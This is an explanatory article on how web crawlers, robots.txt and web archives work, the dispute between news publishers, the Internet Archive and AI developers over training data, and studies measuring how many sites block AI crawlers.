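# AI crawler blocking and the public record used to train and audit models

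## How web crawlers, robots.txt and public web archives work

A web crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, following links from one page to the next. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build their indexes, and libraries use them to keep copies of pages that may later change or vanish. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use crawlers to collect training text. Since 2023 many websites have told AI companies not to crawl them. Since 2025 a growing number of news publishers have also shut out the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that has saved copies of web pages since 1996.

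Developers train models on public copies of the web. Outside researchers use the same copies to find out what a model probably learned from, whether a test question was already online when a developer gathered training data, or what a company's website used to say. Whether a site can refuse the first use and still permit the second depends largely on which program fetched the page, who kept the copy, and what the site owner can forbid.

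### From a news page to a training corpus

When a reader opens an article on a local newspaper's website, the browser requests the page from the newspaper's server, and the server sends it. A crawler requests pages in much the same way. Its request includes a user agent, a short name such as GPTBot or CCBot that identifies the program. The name alone doesn't prove that the crawler is genuine.

CCBot is the crawler of Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that publishes large, regular crawls of the web. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its software lists candidate pages, sorts them by site and distributes them among crawling servers. CCBot waits a few seconds between requests to the same site and slows down when the server returns errors. It takes only a sample of each site's pages, so the school board article may never be included, even if the newspaper has no objection. If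 it is included, the copy is stored on Amazon's cloud service, where anyone can download the crawl in bulk for free. According to *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the websites behind three collections of training text, Common Crawl has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008.

A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and repeated text, so developers filter it before they train on it. The result is a training corpus, the text a model learns from. The three corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited all start from Common Crawl, and their makers all removed duplicates, low-quality pages and personal details such as addresses. C4, which Google researchers built, uses a single crawl from April 2019 and covers about 15.9 million web domains. RefinedWeb, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, uses crawls from 2008 to February 2023 and covers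 33.2 million domains. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, uses crawls from May 2020 to June 2023 and covers 45.2 million. Only about 10.1 million domains appear in all three. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, is also filtered Common Crawl.

Finally, the developer's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The developer no longer needs the newspaper's page after that. If the newspaper blocks CCBot in 2026, later crawls will lack its articles, but whatever Common Crawl copied in April 2019 can still be in C4 and in any model trained on C4. Likewise, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says that a site that restricts Anthropic's training crawler signals that the site's "future materials" should stay out of the company's training data.

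A large part of the training text for many language models comes from Common Crawl, according to Common Crawl. The big developers also run their own crawlers, so an article can reach a model without passing through Common Crawl's.

### From the same page to the Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive's copy of the article goes to the Wayback Machine, a public collection of dated page copies. A reader enters the newspaper's address, picks a date and sees the page roughly as it looked that day. *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (Internet Archive, 2017) describes the aim as complete snapshots, including duplicate pages and the large versions of files. Someone building a corpus would discard much of this material.

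Web archives let researchers study how websites' rules for crawlers have changed, since a live site normally shows only its current rules. For their audit of training corpora, Longpre and colleagues traced these changes from 2016 using the Wayback Machine's old copies of each site's homepage, crawler rules and terms of service. They collected the copies month by month up to April 2024, when the Wayback Machine held about 835 billion pages. Their graphs are uneven where the Archive had gaps.

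### Reading a robots.txt file

Those crawler rules sit in a plain text file called robots.txt, at the top level of a site's address. The newspaper's might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /print/
```

The first three lines name crawlers run by OpenAI, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Because these lines are consecutive, they form one group, and the rule below them applies to all three crawlers. `Disallow: /` covers every path that begins with a slash, which means the whole site. The next two lines let Google's search crawler fetch everything. The asterisk stands for all other crawlers, which may fetch every page except those in the `/print/` folder, where this newspaper keeps printer-friendly duplicates.

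Googlebot may also fetch the `/print/` folder, because a crawler that finds a group with its own name follows that group and ignores the asterisk group. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), the current technical standard, defines this and the other rules for reading the file. When two rules in a group match the same page, the rule with the longer path applies. If the newspaper added `Allow: /about/` to the first group, GPTBot could fetch the pages in that folder and nothing else. When no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page, and a site without a robots.txt file is open to all crawlers. But if the request for robots.txt returns a server error, the crawler must at first treat the entire site as closed.

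The sample file is a blacklist that disallows only the crawlers it names. Changing the last line to `Disallow: /` turns it into a whitelist. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones made this switch on its consumer news sites in May 2026, and the Journal's file now allows a little over 60 named crawlers.

Either way the owner has to know the right names, and the Internet Archive's have caused a good deal of confusion. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, that it does not use "ia_archiver" or two longer variants of that name. News publishers go on disallowing one of the variants in the belief that it does. (The name in the sample file has an oddity of its own: the standard allows only letters, hyphens and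 underscores in a crawler's name, and archive.org_bot contains a full stop.)

### A courtesy from 1994

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Illyes, a co-author of the later standard. Search engines adopted the idea, and it remained an informal custom for more than twenty years. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in September 2022.

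Crawler operators can choose not to follow the formal standard. Its many uses of "MUST", in capitals, only describe what a crawler has to do to comply. Koster writes that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A site owner who wants to keep a folder private needs a password or something like it. Listing the folder in robots.txt makes it less private, since anyone can read the file and learn where the folder is.

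Search engines had their own reasons to obey robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues point out that the file steers crawlers away from useless pages, such as online calendars that generate endless links, and that site owners have less reason to put up harsher defences when crawlers respect it. Site owners benefited too, because search engines send readers to their sites. Site owners and developers now dispute whether AI training also benefits both sides.

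### Who fetches, and what for

AI companies now run several crawlers each and give them separate names. The main ones, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Archive-It service describe them, are these:

| Name in robots.txt | Operator | What the operator does with the page |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | May train models on it |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Uses it for ChatGPT's search results |
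| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Reads it in response to a user's request |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | May train models on it |
| Claude-SearchBot | Anthropic | Uses it to improve search results |
| Claude-User | Anthropic | Reads it in response to a user's request |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Publishes it for anyone to download |
| archive.org_bot | Internet Archive | Keeps it in a web archive |

GPTBot and ClaudeBot are training crawlers. The search and user programs are retrieval crawlers, which fetch pages to answer questions or to build an AI search index. A newspaper can disallow the training crawlers, allow the retrieval crawlers, and still appear in ChatGPT's answers while asking OpenAI not to train on its articles. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person started the request, whereas Anthropic lets sites use robots.txt to block Claude-User as well as its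 other crawlers.

No AI company runs CCBot, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) includes it in a list of 63 AI user agents because AI companies so often use what it collects.

The main limit of robots.txt is that it lets a site specify which crawlers may fetch a page, but not what anyone may do with the copy afterwards. Separate crawler names get around this only when one company both fetches and uses the pages, keeps its purposes apart, and tells the public which name goes with which purpose. Even then, if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the results for both purposes. Google-Extended comes close to a rule about use, though only for Google. Sites can disallow that name to keep their pages out of some Google AI products, even though Googlebot does the actual fetching.

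Publishers can't separate research from training by blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, because the same crawl supplies linguists, historians, auditors of AI models and the developers they audit. If the newspaper admits CCBot to help researchers, developers can download its articles too, including developers whose own crawlers it has blocked by name. If it blocks CCBot to avoid training, researchers also lose the articles. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft pledged support for a common robots.txt signal that addresses training directly (Moon, 2026, *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*). The companies were only starting to put it into practice.

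### Active blocking and terms of service

A site owner who does not want to rely on crawlers choosing to obey robots.txt can use active blocking, which means refusing their requests at the server or having a network company such as Cloudflare do it. This works regardless of what robots.txt contains. Deck reports that the magazine publisher People Inc. blocks all bots this way except those it has chosen to allow.

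Active blocking also has weaknesses. The simplest kind checks only the user agent, so a crawler can evade it by giving a false name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found this kind of blocking on news sites when they sent requests under AI crawlers' names. Sites can do better by checking the IP address a request comes from, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl all publish theirs. But Anthropic cautions that blocking those addresses also prevents its crawlers from reading robots.txt, so the opt-out may not last. Under the robots.txt standard, if a server refuses a request for the file with a status code in the 400 range, the crawler may assume that the site has no restrictions.

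Terms of service are the third instrument, and the only one in which an owner can set out detailed conditions in ordinary language. They can forbid AI training while permitting academic use, or forbid anyone to build a competing service from the site's content. But they are written for human readers, and most crawlers ignore them in practice, according to Longpre and colleagues, though they may help a site in court. The same audit found that a site's terms and its robots.txt frequently contradict each other, so even a conscientious developer has to guess what the owner wants.

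### How Common Crawl and the Internet Archive differ

Common Crawl and the Internet Archive are both nonprofits that copy the web, and news publishers often disallow both in the same robots.txt file. Common Crawl gives companies and academics its data in bulk for research and analysis, with as few restrictions as it can. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, by contrast, is "built for human readers", in Graham's words on the archive's help page, and its staff watch for scraping and limit how fast anyone can download its pages. Graham told Deck and Tameez that its terms of use permit only scholarship and research.

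They also treat robots.txt differently. Common Crawl says that two lines disallowing CCBot will stop its crawler. The Archive has changed its policy. It used to check a site's current robots.txt both when it crawled the site and when it displayed old copies, so a new file could hide pages saved years before. When a business closed and its web address passed to a company that merely held the name, the new holder's robots.txt shut out all crawlers, and the old site's entire history disappeared from public view. The Archive was getting complaints about such cases almost daily.

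In an April 2017 post, the Internet Archive announced that it had stopped consulting robots.txt for US government and military sites a few months earlier, for both crawling and display, and that it was "looking to do this more broadly". For other sites, the Archive was announcing only an intention, though people often cite the post as the moment when it gave up robots.txt.

It is unclear how far the Archive carried out that intention. Its help page on the publishers' blocking, last updated in June 2026, contains nothing on whether the Wayback Machine's own crawlers obey robots.txt today. So the third line of the newspaper's file may or may not keep its articles out of the Wayback Machine. An owner who wants to be sure can block the crawler at the server, or email the Archive to ask it to remove the site's pages and stop crawling the site. The rules are clearer for Archive-It, a service that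 libraries and other institutions use to build their own collections. Its standard crawler obeys robots.txt by default, but an institution can override the file for a particular site if it cannot ask the owner.

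## What site owners, archives and researchers, and AI developers argue

News publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers first and the Internet Archive's later. They accuse the AI companies of profiting from their reporting and taking away the readers who pay for it. Their case against the Archive depends largely on that complaint, because the Archive holds the same articles.

### Site owners: unpaid work, lost readers and a back door

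In a speech to a congress of news executives in Marseille, *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square* (2026), New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger argues that AI companies pay for the engineers, chips and power they need but take data without asking. The Times spent over $2 billion in 2025 on nearly half a million articles, photos, videos and podcasts. Most licence terms are secret, but based on the known deals, Sulzberger thinks less than half of 1 percent of private AI investment in the United States goes to the people and companies whose work became data.

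An AI company might answer that search engines have also copied the news for decades without paying. Sulzberger replies that search engines sent readers back to publishers, who could show them advertisements or sell them subscriptions, while a chatbot that answers the question itself keeps the reader. Citing industry research, he says that getting a Google user to click a link is ten times harder than a decade ago, and that rival AI products send readers to publishers at a rate 96 percent lower than Google search. The largest newspapers lost more than 45 percent of their traffic, on average, over four years. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. More than half of that decade passed before ChatGPT existed, and newspapers' advertising income has been falling for twenty years. Still, Sulzberger quotes Microsoft's head of AI monetisation conceding part of the point, that the old exchange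 of articles for readers "does not translate cleanly to an AI-first world".

Alden Global Capital, a hedge fund that owns the Chicago Tribune and dozens of other dailies, puts more weight on consent. In March 2025 more than 60 of its papers ran the same editorial against OpenAI and Google, which had just asked the White House to let them train on copyrighted material. Axios's *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025) reports that the papers called for "securing permission from, and fairly compensating" the publishers whose work the models draw on. In response to the companies' patriotic argument, the papers wrote that protecting what people create distinguishes the United States from communist China. Eight Alden papers had already sued OpenAI in April 2024 for "purloining millions" of articles, as MediaPost's *License to steal* recounts. In 2026 another 35 publishers,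 which together own about 400 small community papers, filed a related suit. Bothell Reporter's opinion piece *Local newspapers AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (2026) complains that AI companies left out small papers when they began to pay a few large ones.

Publishers with AI licensing deals want to protect the price of their content. USA Today Co., the largest US newspaper chain, formerly called Gannett, licenses content to Meta and Microsoft. Its chief executive, Michael Reed, told investors in April 2026 that the company hopes to sell more by publishing original material every day, digitising its large historical archive, and deploying technology that blocks unauthorised use, according to PPC Land's *USA Today Co makes more money from AI than ads* (2026). Blocking supports these sales because a developer that can get the same articles free elsewhere has less reason to pay. Web archives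 are one such source, since they hold the sort of back catalogue that USA Today Co. is digitising.

The market for old newspaper text predates chatbots. In the Internet Archive's podcast discussion *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors, recalled that a library was negotiating for a large newspaper's data a few years earlier, when the licences ran to six figures. Besides money, the Times's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, considers whether any AI deal lets the company keep "control over how our content is used", according to Digiday's *Media Briefing* on first-quarter earnings (2026). A publisher has no such control over a copy that someone else keeps and displays.

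Publishers describe the Internet Archive as a back door to their content. The Times told Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, that it blocks the Archive's crawler because the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content" without authorisation, including to AI companies. A spokesperson for USA Today Co. spoke of "safeguarding our intellectual property". Both statements appear in *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), a Techdirt article by the technology writer Mike Masnick, who thinks the publishers are wrong. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, calls the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource". But he says, in a video quoted on the Internet Archive's help page, that anything put there will go to the big AI companies and also to everybody building "some kind of subsidiary AI". The Atlantic licensed its articles to OpenAI in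 2024, but that contract does not apply to the many smaller developers Thompson has in mind.

Robert Hahn, who runs business affairs and licensing at the Guardian, gave the most specific account. The Guardian's access logs showed that the Archive's crawlers visited often. Hahn worried mainly about the Archive's API, which lets other programs request data. AI companies look for "readily available, structured databases of content", he told Nieman Lab, in remarks that appear in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. He thought the Wayback Machine was "less risky" because its data is not as well structured. The Guardian therefore removed itself from the API and filtered its article pages out of the Wayback Machine's URL search interface, but left its homepages and topic pages in place. Hahn blames the law of unintended consequences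 rather than the Archive, which he says tends "to be good citizens" (Nieman Lab, *The Weekly Wrap*, 2026).

The Guardian had no documented case of an AI company taking its pages from the Wayback Machine, and no publisher has confirmed one to Nieman Lab. Critics of the blocks emphasize this, but I don't think it settles the matter, since a publisher can defend blocking as a precaution without a documented incident.

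A publisher cannot remove an article from a trained model, and most AI companies conceal what they trained on. A publisher that waits for proof that its articles were used may therefore get it too late to act.

Site owners outside the news business have other reasons for blocking crawlers. Kendra Albert, a media lawyer who took part in the podcast, mentioned the bandwidth costs of heavy crawler traffic and users' objections to having their posts reused. Small sites may block all crawlers because they have no one who can tell them apart. Albert thinks such motives can't be separated from commercial ones at a company like Reddit, which sells its users' posts to AI developers and also blocks the Archive.

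Publishers disagree about blocking AI crawlers. Four executives whose companies had taken a hard line told Digiday's *Media Briefing* (2025) that they were having doubts. One said the company's search specialists had begged colleagues not to block the crawlers, because chatbots had started to send readers. Another thought it "self-defeating to block 100% of everything". The head of a small media company called himself a "free rider" who would leave it to others to sue OpenAI.

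Many journalists depend on the archive their employers block. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says a senior researcher at the Times thanked him for pages the paper could no longer find in its own archives. Graham is not a neutral source, but others tell similar stories. Deck and Tameez report that B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few surviving papers, wrote that he relies heavily on old articles from defunct outlets.

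### Archives and researchers: a block that hits the wrong people

Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He argues that archivists and AI developers copy the same pages for different purposes, and that a dispute over AI development is no reason to stop archiving. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares blocking archives to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies of the paper. EFF (2026) also points out that US courts allowed Google to copy entire books for a searchable index because the index served a different purpose from the books. EFF thinks the same principle protects web archives, even if courts eventually limit AI training. Albert agrees that archives have strong arguments, but cautions that the Supreme Court has never decided a case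 about web archiving.

Graham also disputes that access is "unfettered". He said on the podcast that the files behind the Wayback Machine are generally closed to the public, and that readers reach individual pages through a "thin straw" that is slow by design or at least in practice. The Archive limits download speeds and works with Cloudflare to detect bots. At the request of the Times and some other publishers, it has also switched off the feature that lists large numbers of a site's archived addresses. This answers Hahn's main worry, structured access by machines, fairly directly, but it is not a guarantee. Graham says these measures restrict the service to human readers "by and large" and that his staff respond to new scraping patterns as they emerge, so some people evidently still try to scrape it.

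The archivists' strongest point is probably that blocking hurts libraries, historians and local reporters more than it hurts AI companies. An AI company that wants an article can license it, or ignore robots.txt and take it from the publisher's own site. Historians and local reporters usually can't license articles, and a library that wants to keep publishers' trust won't ignore robots.txt. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, argues that only integrity keeps the Archive from behaving like the scrapers, and that publishers are punishing it for behaving well. But blocking the Archive may still close one route to the articles, and Thompson's small developers may not have the means to use the others. How much the blocks achieve depends on how many developers would otherwise have gone through the Archive.

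Researchers have a similar complaint about rules written with AI companies in mind. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective, warned in its audit of training corpora (Longpre and colleagues) that closing the web would affect academic research and noncommercial AI as well as commercial developers. The audit relied on old copies in the Wayback Machine.

Albert sees the same thing in the courts. Researchers who look for discrimination on online platforms use the same scraping tools as companies that resell data. Fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission, depends partly on the purpose of the copying, but liability under laws against unauthorised access to computers mostly doesn't. If Reddit wins a case against a commercial scraper under those access laws, the precedent can bind a university researcher too.

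Archived news also lets readers check the publishers. Albert described a bot that compares the Times's headlines when they first appear with the versions twenty minutes later, which reveals unannounced changes. Albert doesn't believe the Times blocks the Archive to hide its corrections. Masnick worries that if careful newspapers withdraw while content farms and conspiracy sites stay, historians will find plenty of rumour from 2025 and not much reporting.

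Campaigners have run two appeals that press coverage can easily confuse. Fight for the Future, EFF and the advocacy group Public Knowledge organised a letter for journalists to sign, which Fight for the Future's *Letter Sign-On* (2026) prints in full. The signers thank the Archive for preserving their work and for staying away from "paywall circumvention or irresponsible scraping". They ask nothing of publishers and share their economic complaint, writing that AI-generated answers undermine the need to click through to news sites and threaten their income. More than 200 journalists signed, including the television host Rachel Maddow.

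The second appeal is a petition for the general public, which Fight for the Future launched on World Press Freedom Day in May 2026. It demands that the Times, The Atlantic, USA Today and other outlets publicly commit to working with the Archive to keep their news in the Wayback Machine. By June it had more than 20,000 signatures, according to Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026). The journalists' letter is better evidence of what newsrooms think, but it shows gratitude to the Archive rather than agreement on what publishers should do.

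The Archive's defenders disagree about AI. Graham's case depends on keeping AI companies out of the Wayback Machine. Masnick would rather AI tools included good journalism, and fears that chatbots will otherwise rely on worse sources. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, considers the archives collateral damage. He calls Common Crawl and the Archive the "good guys" but says that "the bad guys" such as OpenAI use them. That second point is close to what the publishers fear, which makes his support awkward for Graham. But his remark covers both organisations, and only Common Crawl sets out to supply web pages in bulk.

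### AI developers: a right to learn, and a courtesy

According to Axios, AI companies say that training on public pages is fair use and compare it to how search engines catalogue the web. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts or ideas in it. Developers say training needs no one's permission because it extracts general patterns from an enormous number of texts to produce something new. Sulzberger answers that a model can get the facts only by copying whole articles, and that it can then reproduce protected wording as well.

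In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a copyright policy that would protect the "freedom to learn". It said that letting models train on copyrighted material was necessary to "strengthen America's lead" over China, as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Wants 'License to Steal' Copyrighted Material in Plea to Trump* (2025). Google also told the White House that month that winning the AI race was important to national security, but did not tie this as explicitly to copyright. It complained instead about long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners.

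Sulzberger dismisses the complaint about negotiations, pointing out that data centres cost far more than lawyers. His argument is strong against a company that won't negotiate with the Times, but much weaker for the web as a whole. RefinedWeb alone draws on tens of millions of domains. No developer could sign contracts with all of their owners, and many owners would be impossible to find. A rule requiring permission in advance would probably limit developers to text from large publishers with licensing departments and text that is free of copyright. EFF, which defends the Archive, also thinks there is "a strong case" that training is fair use.

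If training is lawful without permission, honouring an opt-out is a courtesy. OpenAI took this position in January 2024 when it responded to the Times's lawsuit, saying that training is fair use but that it provides an opt-out because that is the right thing to do. It added that the Times had used the opt-out in August 2023. Anthropic also lets sites refuse its crawlers, and in October 2026 four large companies went further by pledging to support a common signal. Developers can fairly say that they gave site owners a choice before any US court required it.

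But the developers also decide what their opt-outs cover. Telling GPTBot not to crawl a site doesn't affect the copies that Common Crawl and the Archive keep. Hahn and Thompson are trying to close this gap by restricting the Archive, so the developers' narrow opt-outs partly cause the archivists' problem.

The developers' other main argument is that models need a wide range of data. OpenAI told a committee of the British House of Lords that nobody could build the best current models without copyrighted work, because copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and government documents. It said a model trained only on books that are out of copyright would be of little use to people now. Sulzberger says OpenAI "confessed" its need for copyrighted work, but this context makes the statement less of a confession.

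OpenAI has also argued that no single source, including the Times, matters much to what its models learn. Sulzberger counters that the Times was the largest source of proprietary data in one major training set, and quotes a Microsoft vice president who said that "premium content meaningfully improves response quality". Both sides could be right, since removing all newspapers from a corpus might make a large difference even if removing just one had no measurable effect. The Microsoft remark is about answer quality, which can improve when a chatbot looks up a good article, whether or not the model trained on it.

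Some people who want journalism to survive partly support AI developers on the question of competition with publishers. Some copyright owners argue that AI output harms them by flooding the market with rival works, even when it copies no particular passage. *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI* takes seriously the warning that a rule recognizing this harm would give publishers "unchecked veto power" over anything that might compete with them. The article says that no industry deserves to exist for its own sake but that a democracy needs journalism, and it leaves open how to pay for that journalism.

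AI companies differ over payment. Microsoft runs a marketplace for publishers' content and Meta pays USA Today Co., but Sulzberger says Anthropic has been unwilling to pay for the journalism it uses. He finds it troubling that companies sign deals while telling courts and lawmakers that they owe nothing. Albert's comments on Reddit suggest that a company can consistently do both, because paying may get it better-organised data and someone to answer questions about it, which scraping does not provide.

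A smaller group of developers, who publish their training data or describe it in detail, argue that good models can be built while respecting site owners' objections. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, together with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, released the Apertus models in September 2025. They honoured late objections by checking which sites disallowed AI crawlers in early 2025 and removing those sites' pages from crawls made years before. The nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners went further with the Common Pile, a corpus released in 2025 that uses only text that was openly licensed or in the public domain. That comes close to the permission Alden's papers demand. Both projects weaken the claim that developers cannot comply with owners' wishes, though neither can show that a company at the frontier could do the same without falling behind.

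### The factual questions on which they part

Some of this dispute is about values, such as whether a writer should have a say in what machines learn from. Much of it turns on questions that evidence could answer:

1. How much of the web has closed to AI crawlers, and do the crawlers obey? Developers present the opt-out as a working choice. Sulzberger cites a study in which about 30 percent of AI bots' scrapes violated explicit restrictions. If he is right, robots.txt mainly stops the operators who were willing to cooperate.
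2. What do training corpora lose when sites opt out? Masnick expects careful journalism to go missing and poor sources to remain. A corpus might also keep most of its old news and lose only recent articles.
3. How much worse does a model become when its developer obeys opt-outs? The large companies stress breadth, and the builders of Apertus think they can manage without the excluded pages.
4. Who gets paid, and who gets access? Publishers hope that blocking will lead to licences. Small papers say AI companies have passed them over, and researchers seldom have a budget for six-figure data.
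5. Do AI developers take training text from the Wayback Machine? Publishers consider the risk serious enough to act on, and Graham says they have very little evidence, if any. The answer has to be weighed against what the public loses when the Archive cannot save a page.
6. Can outsiders check AI models and developers' claims without public copies of the web? Researchers say they need old pages and open crawls. A publisher could reply that private access for approved researchers would do.
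7. Can a law or a technical signal admit an archivist and turn away an AI company? Graham and EFF assume that the two uses can be kept apart. Publishers who block both have decided that, for now, they can't rely on it.

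## How much of the web is closed to AI crawlers, and whether crawlers obey

Longpre and colleagues give three figures for how much training text had closed to AI by April 2024: about 5 percent, more than 25 percent, and 45 percent. The figures differ because they measure different things. Later studies instead measured the share of websites that block AI crawlers, and put it between 2 and 25 percent, depending on which sites they counted.

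### Three percentages from one audit

The audit covered about 14,000 web domains. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that supply the most text to each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, about 3,950 in total after removing duplicates. They then drew another 10,000 at random from the domains that appear in all three corpora.

The study counted tokens rather than sites, so a site with a million articles counts for far more than one with three pages. A token is restricted if it comes from a site whose robots.txt closes the entire site to at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. If a newspaper closes its whole site only to OpenAI, all its text therefore counts as restricted, even though the other six may still fetch it. None of the text counts as restricted if the newspaper closes most of its folders to all seven but leaves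 a few open.

By this measure, the restricted share of the three full corpora rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose within a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the corpus, which is the source of the "more than 25 percent" figure. Large sites restrict crawlers much more often than small ones, with a restrictive robots.txt on 38.4 percent of the top 100 domains and 3.4 percent of the random sample. Small sites together supply most of the text.

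The 45 percent is the share of C4's tokens that come from sites whose terms of service forbid crawling or AI use, whatever their robots.txt contains. If the bakery copied its terms from a template that bans automated access and never wrote a robots.txt rule against any crawler, its text would count towards the 45 percent but not the 5 percent.

The 45 percent mostly reflects restrictions that predate the backlash against AI, though people sometimes cite it as a measure of that backlash. Terms that mention generative AI only became common in 2024. Restrictions on crawling in the terms grew by 26 to 53 percent in the year to April 2024, so roughly two thirds or more of them were already in place a year earlier. The estimate is also rough. The audit's detailed results put C4 at 43.2 percent, give or take 15 points, and RefinedWeb at 52.8 percent, give or take 30.

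The restrictions also vary widely among the seven organisations. Among C4's largest domains, sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9 percent of the tokens. The figure was 13.3 percent for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8 percent for Google's AI crawler, 4.1 percent for Meta and 3.2 percent for the Internet Archive. The phrase "a quarter of the best sources" therefore fairly described the restrictions on OpenAI in 2024 but greatly overstated those on Meta.

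### Counts since 2024

Longpre and colleagues also projected their curves a year ahead, to April 2025. They expected that another 2 to 4 percent of the three corpora's tokens would become restricted by then, along with another 7 to 11 percent of the tokens from the largest sites. These increases are smaller than the ones they had just measured, which implied that the first rush of blocking would slow.

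Later researchers have mostly counted websites instead of tokens, which makes the forecast hard to check. The nearest comparison is *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), which sampled popular sites' pages in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational text. Over 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Longpre and colleagues found 13.3 percent for Common Crawl in 2024, so the increase is about what the forecast implies. This is weak confirmation, because the two corpora contain different text and because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the address of each page, so they also caught sites that close only some of their folders.

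Their main count covers the million websites that Chrome users visit most. They fetched the sites' robots.txt files in September 2025 and found that 10.6 percent barred GPTBot completely, 9.5 percent barred CCBot, 9.1 percent ClaudeBot and 8.9 percent Google-Extended. The share barring GPTBot was higher among the most popular sites, at 13.4 percent of the top 100,000 and 25.2 percent of the top thousand. Some of this blocking is not specific to AI, since 4.0 percent of the million sites barred even Googlebot, and most of those probably want no crawlers at all. But the share that barred Googlebot stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, while the share that barred GPTBot climbed from the summer of 2023, when OpenAI announced the crawler's name.

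Blocking seems to have grown slowly since then. TechnologyChecker, a vendor that analyses the robots.txt files Cloudflare collects, reports that the share closing the whole site to GPTBot rose from 7.15 percent in September 2025 to 8.11 percent a year later. Over the same year, the share explicitly allowing GPTBot tripled, from 2.51 to 7.69 percent. Chowdhury (2026) notes in *terms.txt* that GPTBot is now both the AI crawler that sites most often disallow by name and the one they most often allow.

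Fear of losing readers may explain some of the new permissions. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) cites Rutgers and Wharton research in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

Two further counts from 2026 give lower figures. HasData, which sells web-scraping tools, found that 7.9 percent of the 10,000 top-ranked sites bar GPTBot and 10.3 percent bar at least one AI crawler, compared with more than half of news publishers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers a random sample of 600 sites belonging to young software and finance companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. The researchers set their rules for reading the sites' robots.txt files in advance and fetched the files on 7 October 2026. Of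 the 569 sites with a usable answer, only 18 (3.2 percent) blocked any training crawler. GPTBot's name appeared in 98 files, but only 11 sites blocked it.

Startups want strangers to find their websites, which are mostly marketing and documentation, so they have little to protect. Mehri and colleagues say that their results don't apply to publishers or to the web at large. They work for a company that sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, though that gives them no obvious reason to undercount blocks.

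| Source | Date | What it counted | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from C4's largest sites, closed to OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top thousand sites, closed to GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites, closed to GPTBot | 10.6% |
| TechnologyChecker | September 2026 | robots.txt files that Cloudflare read, closed to GPTBot | 8.11% |
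| HasData | 2026 | Top 10,000 sites, closed to GPTBot | 7.9% |
| Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 569 startup sites, closed to GPTBot on at least one of six common pages | 1.9% |

The rows of this table cover different sites, so they should not be read from top to bottom as a decline. Even lists of "top" sites differ. HasData's 7.9 percent for the top 10,000 is well below what Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for the top 100,000, probably in part because HasData used Tranco, a ranking of domains that includes many addresses serving other machines rather than readers. Such addresses seldom have a robots.txt. Cloudflare found a robots.txt on only 37 percent of its own top 10,000 domains, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found one on 55.6 percent of the sites that Chrome users visit. The denominator also matters, because a share of robots.txt files leaves out every site that has no file.

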